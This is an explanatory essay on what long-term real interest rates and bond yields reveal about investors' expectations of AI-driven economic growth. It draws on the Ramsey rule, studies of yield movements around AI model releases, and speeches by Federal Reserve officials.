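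Higher expected short rates could mean a higher r* or a longer fight against inflation. Consumer prices rose by 3.7% in the year to September, and the Federal Reserve raised its rate that month. Expected growth is harder to rule out as a cause than in 2022, because a rise of only one or two points would explain the whole increase, though that would still be a very large revision by the standards of professional forecasts.

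Long real yields can move substantially within two weeks on news unrelated to growth. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Lawler, in a second note published by McBride, attributes a similar jump in mortgage-bond yields that week to an unexpectedly high inflation report and to Federal Reserve officials who favoured higher rates. If growth explained the 29-basis-point rise, investors would have had to raise their ten-year growth forecast by 0.3 to 0.6 points in ten days, and a report on October's consumer prices was no reason to do so.

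## What can real rates reveal about expectations of AI-driven growth?

Long-term real rates would rise well outside their usual range if investors became nearly certain that AI would soon make the economy grow by 30% a year. Rates are much less informative about whether investors expect ordinary productivity gains or see a small chance of explosive growth. A 20% chance of explosive growth within thirty years would raise the thirty-year real yield by only about 0.7 percentage points, and news unrelated to AI has often moved yields by more.

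### The argument from low yields

In an essay first posted in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that thirty- to fifty-year real rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They concluded that either such AI was unlikely to arrive in the next thirty to fifty years, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

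In their later paper, Chow and colleagues counted AI as transformative if it made world GDP grow by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times as fast as now. With impatience (ρ) of 1% and σ = 1, the Ramsey rule gives a real rate of 31% in years of 30% growth. With σ = 2 the rate is 16%, and with σ = 0.5 it is 61%. Even the lowest of these is far above any long-term real rate of recent decades.

They also considered the risk that AI causes human extinction. People who may not be alive to spend their savings have less reason to save, so each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about one point to the real rate. High real rates could therefore mean that investors expect either rapid growth from AI or a high risk of extinction.

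Share prices are a worse guide to growth expectations, because faster growth raises both future dividends and the rate at which investors discount them. If dividends grow at rate g, a share's price is 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividend. Suppose ρ is 3%, r follows the Ramsey rule, and growth rises from 1% to 2%. The price then rises from 40 to 50 times the dividend if σ = 2, falls from 25 to 20 times if σ = 0.5, and does not change if σ = 1. Extinction risk would lower share prices whatever σ is.

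The argument depends on bond prices reflecting what well-informed people believe. An investor who expects explosive growth can bet against long-term bonds and profit when others come to agree. But the bet may lose money for years, and the profit is worth little if it arrives only after AI has made everyone rich or killed them. Many people in the AI industry expect much faster growth than bond prices seem to imply, and *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026) discusses why.

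### How much would a chance of explosive growth raise yields?

The rate of 31% applies only if explosive growth is certain. Suppose a bond makes a single inflation-adjusted payment of one dollar in thirty years, and investors see a probability p that explosive growth will begin well before then. If it does, they will be so rich that the dollar will be worth almost nothing to them. They will therefore pay only about 1 − p of what they would otherwise have paid, and the yield rises by:

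−ln(1 − p) / 30

If p, the probability of fast growth, is 20%, the bond loses 20% of its price, which adds 0.74 percentage points to its annual yield over thirty years. The effect is small because the bond keeps its full value in the other 80% of cases. A 20% chance of fast growth cannot lower the price by more than 20%, however fast that growth is.

Expecting a higher risk of extinction would also raise real rates. The median machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey cited by Chow and colleagues gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. If investors saw a 10% chance of extinction within thirty years, the thirty-year yield would be only 0.35 percentage points higher.

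The formula gives an upper limit, because a dollar would keep some value even after years of explosive growth. The table below compares this limit with the rise in the thirty-year real yield when growth is 1% a year for twenty years and then 30% a year for ten. Both are in percentage points.

| Probability of explosive growth | Later dollar becomes worthless | 30% growth for the last ten years, σ = 1 | 30% growth for the last ten years, σ = 2 |
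|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 2.31 | 2.13 | 1.61 |
| 80% | 5.36 | 4.70 | 3.16 |
| 95% | 9.99 | 7.60 | 4.33 |

Chow and colleagues' argument relies on the effect of explosive growth being large enough to outweigh every other influence on real rates. The effect is that large only if investors are close to certain that explosive growth is coming. World long-term real rates fell by about 4.5 percentage points between the 1980s and the mid-2010s, and the US ten-year real yield rose by 2.6 points in nine months of 2022, mainly because of monetary policy. A 50% chance of explosive growth within thirty years would change real rates by less than either of these amounts.

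The effect is much larger if explosive growth could come soon. A 20% chance that explosive growth makes a dollar worthless within ten years would add 2.2 percentage points to the ten-year yield, and a 50% chance would add 6.9. Ten-year yields are therefore a fairly good test of whether investors expect explosive growth in the next few years, but it is hard to tell from thirty-year yields whether they expect it in their lifetimes.

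Chow and colleagues' argument was stronger when they first made it than it is now. Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which they call influential, had put the median date for transformative AI at 2040. If investors in late 2021 had seen a 50% chance of explosive growth or extinction by 2051, that would have added about 2.3 percentage points to the thirty-year real yield. The yield was then −0.59%, so without AI it would have been about −2.9%, which is hard to believe. By April 2026 the yield was 2.67%. Subtracting the same 2.3 points leaves about 0.4%, which is plausible and higher than the actual yield in 2021.

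### What would ordinary productivity gains do?

Most economists expect much smaller effects. In his speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr (2026) cited an estimate that AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. The upper end would match the gains from information technology in the late 1990s. If each extra point of expected growth raises the real rate by 0.5 to 1 point, as the survey data and simple models suggest, AI would raise it by 0.15 to 0.9 points.

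An effect of that size would be hard to detect in bond prices. The ten-year real yield rose by 0.29 points in ten days in November 2026, after news about inflation and monetary policy. A rise of 0.9 points could matter a lot for public debt and monetary policy, but if it built up over several years, nobody could separate it from the effects of changes in deficits, saving or the term premium using yields alone.

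In a 2023 survey of European economists that Chow and colleagues cite, 64% chose the answer that AI would raise world growth to 4–6% a year over the next decade, although many of them commented that they expected a smaller increase. World growth has averaged 3–4%, so that answer implies an increase of perhaps one to two percentage points, and a rise in real rates of 0.5 to 2 points.

Even a correct estimate of expected growth would not show how much of it investors attribute to AI. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, reports in *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics* (2026) that American productivity growth averaged 2.2% a year from the start of 2020 to the third quarter of 2025, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle. He mentions labour-saving technology bought during the pandemic and a wave of new businesses as possible causes, and notes that most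 economists think the bulk of AI's gains are still to come. Barr adds that AI might only replace the fading effects of earlier inventions. In that case, expected growth would not rise even if AI were very valuable.

### From growth of 2% to growth of 30%

Nobody has observed how real rates respond when people expect growth of 30%. The estimates from professional forecasts come from countries where expected growth was mostly below 10%, and the main estimates exclude forecast revisions larger than half a percentage point. With a slope of 0.5 to 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate by 14 to 28 percentage points, but this assumes the relationship stays linear far outside the data.

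Uncertainty alone would make the relationship between expected growth and yields nonlinear. In the table's middle case, with σ = 1, a 20% chance of explosive growth raises average expected growth over thirty years by 1.9 points a year but raises the yield by only 0.7 points. The slope is 0.36, whereas it would be 1 if growth were certain. Assuming a slope of 1 would therefore overestimate the effect on yields almost threefold.

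The value people place on extra consumption could also change. After ten years of 30% growth, consumption would be about fourteen times its starting level. If people could buy only more of what they buy now, an extra dollar would matter little. But explosive growth might also bring new goods, such as treatments that greatly extend life, and people might save to afford them. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) presents a version of this objection, that "economic growth" is not really one thing. New goods are a minor exception when growth is 2% or 3%, but a serious problem for predictions about technology that might transform medicine and science.

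History provides only weak guidance. Real rates fell during the Industrial Revolution, but growth accelerated far less and far more gradually then. In the fast-growing Asian economies of the late twentieth century, saving rose by more than investment. These cases don't refute the prediction for AI, but they are reasons not to treat a response of 14 to 28 points as settled.

Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca show how much predicted interest rates depend on a model's assumptions. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives, because wealth will determine their share of the gains. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16% well before any breakthrough. In his 2026 model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, growth rises from 2% to 11% but the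 safe rate falls to near zero. The gap between the expected return on shares and the safe rate widens from 6 to more than 20 percentage points.

### Do yields rise when AI improves?

Andrews and Farboodi tested how bond investors react to news about AI. They studied American yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model. If investors had raised their forecasts of growth and wanted to save less, yields should have risen.

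Yields fell instead. At some maturities, they fell by an average of more than ten basis points from thirty trading days before a model release to thirty trading days after it. Real yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. Most of the movement began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, possibly because outside testers often see models early.

They then divided the releases using forecasts from the website Metaculus of when the first general AI system will exist. Around 17 releases, the median forecast moved earlier, which suggests that investors were getting good news about the pace of AI, and yields fell clearly. Around the other 13, the forecast moved later and yields did not change significantly.

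Andrews and Farboodi used three tests to check whether chance could explain the results. The first compares the actual release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. The second keeps the release dates but shifts the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The third ranks the releases by how much forecasts moved and by how much yields moved, and tests whether the rankings agree. The table gives p-values corrected for the number of bonds they examined. A low p-value means a pattern this strong would rarely occur by chance if AI news had no effect.

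| Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| Random dates, all releases | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Shifted yields, all releases | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Random dates, releases that shortened forecasts | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Shifted yields, releases that shortened forecasts | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Random dates, releases that lengthened forecasts | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Agreement between forecast and yield changes | 0.003 | 0.441 |

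The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter windows and weak for the longer ones, as expected, because yields also move a lot for other reasons. If a ten-year yield typically moves by six basis points a day, random changes over sixty days usually add up to about 46 basis points. Averaging 30 independent windows reduces this to about eight, which is close to the size of the fall.

The windows are also far from independent, because sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025 and almost every trading day of that year is within fifteen trading days of one of them. Andrews and Farboodi try to separate the overlapping effects with a regression that assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up. The result doesn't seem to depend on any single event, since it keeps its direction when they leave out any one, two or three dates. It also keeps its direction when they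 control for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

Christensen and Rudebusch found a similar pattern using windows of only three days, which include much less unrelated news. Between late 2022 and September 2025, their four estimates of r*, which exclude the term premium, fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points around AI releases. The ten-year real yield fell by about 97 basis points on the same days, so changes in r* probably explain only part of the fall in yields. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* suggests that AI may increase demand for safe assets and lower both term premiums and neutral rates.

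AI releases therefore do not explain why r* estimates have risen since the pandemic. On average, the four estimates rose by 116 basis points from their low points to September 2025. News about government budgets added about 23 basis points, while the estimates fell by 28 in the days around AI releases and by 23 in the days around Federal Reserve meetings. Christensen and Rudebusch call the remaining rise a puzzle. They acknowledge that investors may learn about AI gradually, from company results and everyday use, rather than on release dates. Their data also end before the rise in real yields during 2026.

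### Why might good news about AI lower yields?

In the simplest model, where everyone shares in the same consumption, a fall in yields means investors expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall through growth alone, the average AI release would have to lower expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, assuming σ = 0.5. Over 30 releases that adds up to about 1.5 points, which is most of the growth rich countries can normally expect. It is hard to see why investors would become so pessimistic after learning that AI is improving faster than forecasters thought.

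A fall in the perceived chance of an extreme outcome is no more plausible as an explanation. Investors would have to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction, or of such abundance that money no longer matters, by 0.098 percentage points per release, or 2.9 points in total. That requires an estimate of at least 2.9% a year in 2022, equivalent to a 59% chance over thirty years. Andrews and Farboodi also found that ordinary Treasuries became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones around the releases. An extreme outcome would make both kinds of bond equally worthless, so a change in its probability cannot be the whole explanation.

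Maresca's 2026 model offers a different explanation, based on how the gains from AI are distributed. If AI makes shareholders much richer but threatens the wages of people who mostly hold safe bonds, those bondholders expect to be poorer. They therefore save more and accept a lower yield, even though the economy as a whole grows faster. The Ramsey rule still describes their behaviour, but the relevant g is the growth of their own consumption, not of GDP.

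A comparison by Daniel Björkegren offers some support for this. Building on the work of Andrews and Farboodi, he found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their developers control, but rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, more people would expect to be richer and so would save less. But open models also reduce the profits of leading laboratories, and many come from China, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing the gains.

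Ricardo Caballero suggests that the gains go to wealthy households, which save a large share of any increase in their wealth. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this extra saving lowers interest rates, which helps sustain high share prices and AI investment. In this account, rates can fall without anyone becoming poorer. Research on inequality and the fall in r* provides independent support for the mechanism, but not as an explanation of what happens within weeks of a model release.

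Both explanations imply that good news about AI should raise share prices. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear effect on the S&P 500 or on the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for AI. This is only weak evidence against the explanations, because share prices are volatile. If the S&P 500 moves by about 1% on a typical day, an average effect of less than about 3% would be hard to detect in 30 windows of about three months each.

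AI could also make government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that tax revenue rises with GDP while much public spending does not. They cite official estimates that if annual productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the American government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion on mandatory programmes. Faster growth would raise revenue by more than spending, so investors might accept a lower yield on Treasuries even if the true safe rate rose.

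They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of federal debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, and lower nominal yields by about 70 basis points, though the same post elsewhere gives 101 basis points. Both yield estimates seem too large. They imply that half a point of extra growth would lower yields by several percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in yields during 2026 unless investors expected almost no extra growth from AI. Congress might also spend the extra revenue or cut taxes, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

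Other prices provide little support for this explanation. The cost of insuring against a US government default did not move consistently around the releases. Yields on financially sound companies' bonds fell along with Treasury yields. If only the government had become safer, the gap between the two should have widened when AI progressed faster than expected, but it did not. But AI news may also make some companies safer, which would hide a change in the gap.

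Fear of a disaster that people survive could also lower yields, because safe bonds would be especially valuable if AI destroyed many jobs or much of the economy. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, develops this idea to explain why both shares and bonds might become more expensive as AI improves. Fear of extinction has the opposite effect on yields, because nobody would be left to spend the money.

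Of these explanations, uneven gains fit the evidence best, because they can account for falling yields on both corporate and government bonds and for the contrast between closed and open models. The data do not rule out the others, and several could operate together. But if any of them is right, investors can expect large effects from AI without real yields rising, so low yields are weaker evidence of low expectations.

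### What central bankers expect

Federal Reserve officials disagree about AI and interest rates. In February 2026, Barr argued that AI would raise r* for the two usual reasons, more investment by firms and less saving by households. He concluded that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". He had modestly raised his long-run estimate of r* in 2025 because of higher productivity.

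Jefferson gave the same two reasons earlier that month but was more cautious. He thought a lasting increase in productivity growth would probably raise the neutral rate, "at least temporarily". According to Yardeni Research's (2026) summary of speeches, Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, suggested that AI investment might already be raising it.

Kevin Warsh, then the nominee for Federal Reserve chairman and now the chairman, had argued that AI would make lower rates possible, as Mena and Towfighi report in *Trump's Fed pick says AI could push down interest rates soon*. He called AI "structurally disinflationary" because it makes goods and services cheaper to produce. Stephen Miran, a former governor, took a similar view. Christensen and Rudebusch interpret this as effectively implying a lower r*.

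The two sides may partly be describing different situations. In the Chicago Fed's simulation, the central bank raises its rate if people foresee faster productivity growth and cuts it if the growth keeps surprising them. Warsh's argument is reasonable for unexpected gains that lower inflation, but it does not show that r* would be lower once people expected those gains to continue, since they would then want to spend and invest more.

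By November 2026 the debate had shifted toward inflation. In *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, Rugaber (2026) reports that Warsh said AI could speed up the discovery of new ideas and sustain growth well above its long-run average, but also warned of job losses and a fall in share prices. Warsh did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blamed data centre construction for faster price increases and had signalled support for raising rates again.

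These speeches are poor evidence that AI has changed the neutral rate, r*. Barr and Jefferson used standard theory to predict a higher r*, just as earlier officials used the same theory to lower their forecasts of r* when growth slowed. Investors may still react to their views, so if policymakers believe AI raises r*, long-term yields could rise before anyone knows whether the policymakers are right.

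### Borrowing for data centres

AI can raise real rates before it raises incomes, because firms need money now for chips, buildings and power, and they compete for savings with the government and other borrowers. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice that.

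The extra $380 billion is about 1.2% of American GDP. Under Rachel and Smith's conversion, a lasting increase in investment of this size would raise the rate by about 27 basis points if Americans had to supply all the savings. If the whole world supplied them, the rate would rise by about 7 basis points, because world output is roughly four times American output.

A calculation based on debt gives a similar result. Barr cites an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years, about 3% of GDP, and says that other estimates are higher. If company debt affects rates as much as public debt does, at about three basis points per percentage point of GDP, this borrowing would raise rates by roughly ten basis points. A surge in bond sales could have a larger effect for a while, but these estimates are much smaller than the rise of about one percentage point in the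 ten-year real yield over the year to December 2026.

Investment on this scale shows that some people expect a great deal from AI. Wachter and Wachter argue that the technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their spending. They use a model with rare productivity booms to work out what growth would justify the investment. Andrews and Farboodi describe the result as high expected GDP growth with large uncertainty. But the companies' managers are not typical bond investors, and a company may invest because it fears losing to a rival, even if the industry earns a poor return.

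Data-centre spending could also raise yields even if AI later disappoints. The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?* notes that AI investment is clearly adding to demand, but the productivity statistics do not yet show gains in supply. If investors expect this spending to last five years, real rates should rise mostly over those five years. If they expect lasting growth in consumption, rates for loans that begin ten or twenty years from now should rise as well.

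### What would low, rising or falling yields mean?

Any estimate of the probability that investors assign to explosive growth depends on what yields would be without that possibility. The table below uses the formula for a dollar that becomes worthless to work backward from actual yields. It shows how likely explosive growth or extinction before maturity would have to be to explain each yield, under several assumptions about what the yield would otherwise have been. The calculation treats each Treasury bond as if it made a single payment at maturity.

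| Real yield without explosive growth or extinction | Thirty-year bond, late 2021 (yield −0.59%) | Thirty-year bond, April 2026 (yield 2.67%) | Ten-year bond, December 2026 (yield 2.90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1% | 12% | 67% | 32% |
| 0% | none | 55% | 25% |
| 1% | none | 39% | 17% |
| 2% | none | 18% | 9% |

When real yields are near or below zero, as they were in 2021, we can conclude that investors don't expect explosive growth that would benefit most savers. Such yields don't show that investors are right, or that they expect no gains from AI at all. They also don't rule out explosive growth whose gains go mainly to a few people.

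Current ten-year real yields imply only that investors see at most about a one-in-four chance of explosive growth early enough to make a dollar worthless to them within ten years, and this assumes that those yields would not otherwise be negative. The thirty-year yield is consistent with almost any view of the chance over thirty years. If r* is about 1% without AI and investors want a term premium of one point, the underlying yield is 2% and the implied chance is 18%. If the underlying yield is instead 1%, the implied chance is 39%. Estimates of r* alone differ by more than two percentage points, so neither figure is a useful measure of what investors believe.

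A further rise in yields would be better evidence of expected growth if it appeared in rates for distant years, in many countries at once, and on safe corporate bonds as well as government bonds. Growth forecasts should also rise. If they did not, the more likely cause would be heavier public borrowing, tighter monetary policy or weaker demand for long-term bonds. A rise limited to the next few years, alongside heavy borrowing by technology companies, would be evidence of an investment boom rather than of expected growth in incomes.

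A fall in yields could mean that investors had lost faith in AI, or that they expected its gains to go to other people. Share prices and investment would help distinguish these explanations. If investors had lost faith, technology shares and spending on data centres should fall too. If they expected others to gain, shares should hold up or rise while wage forecasts weakened.
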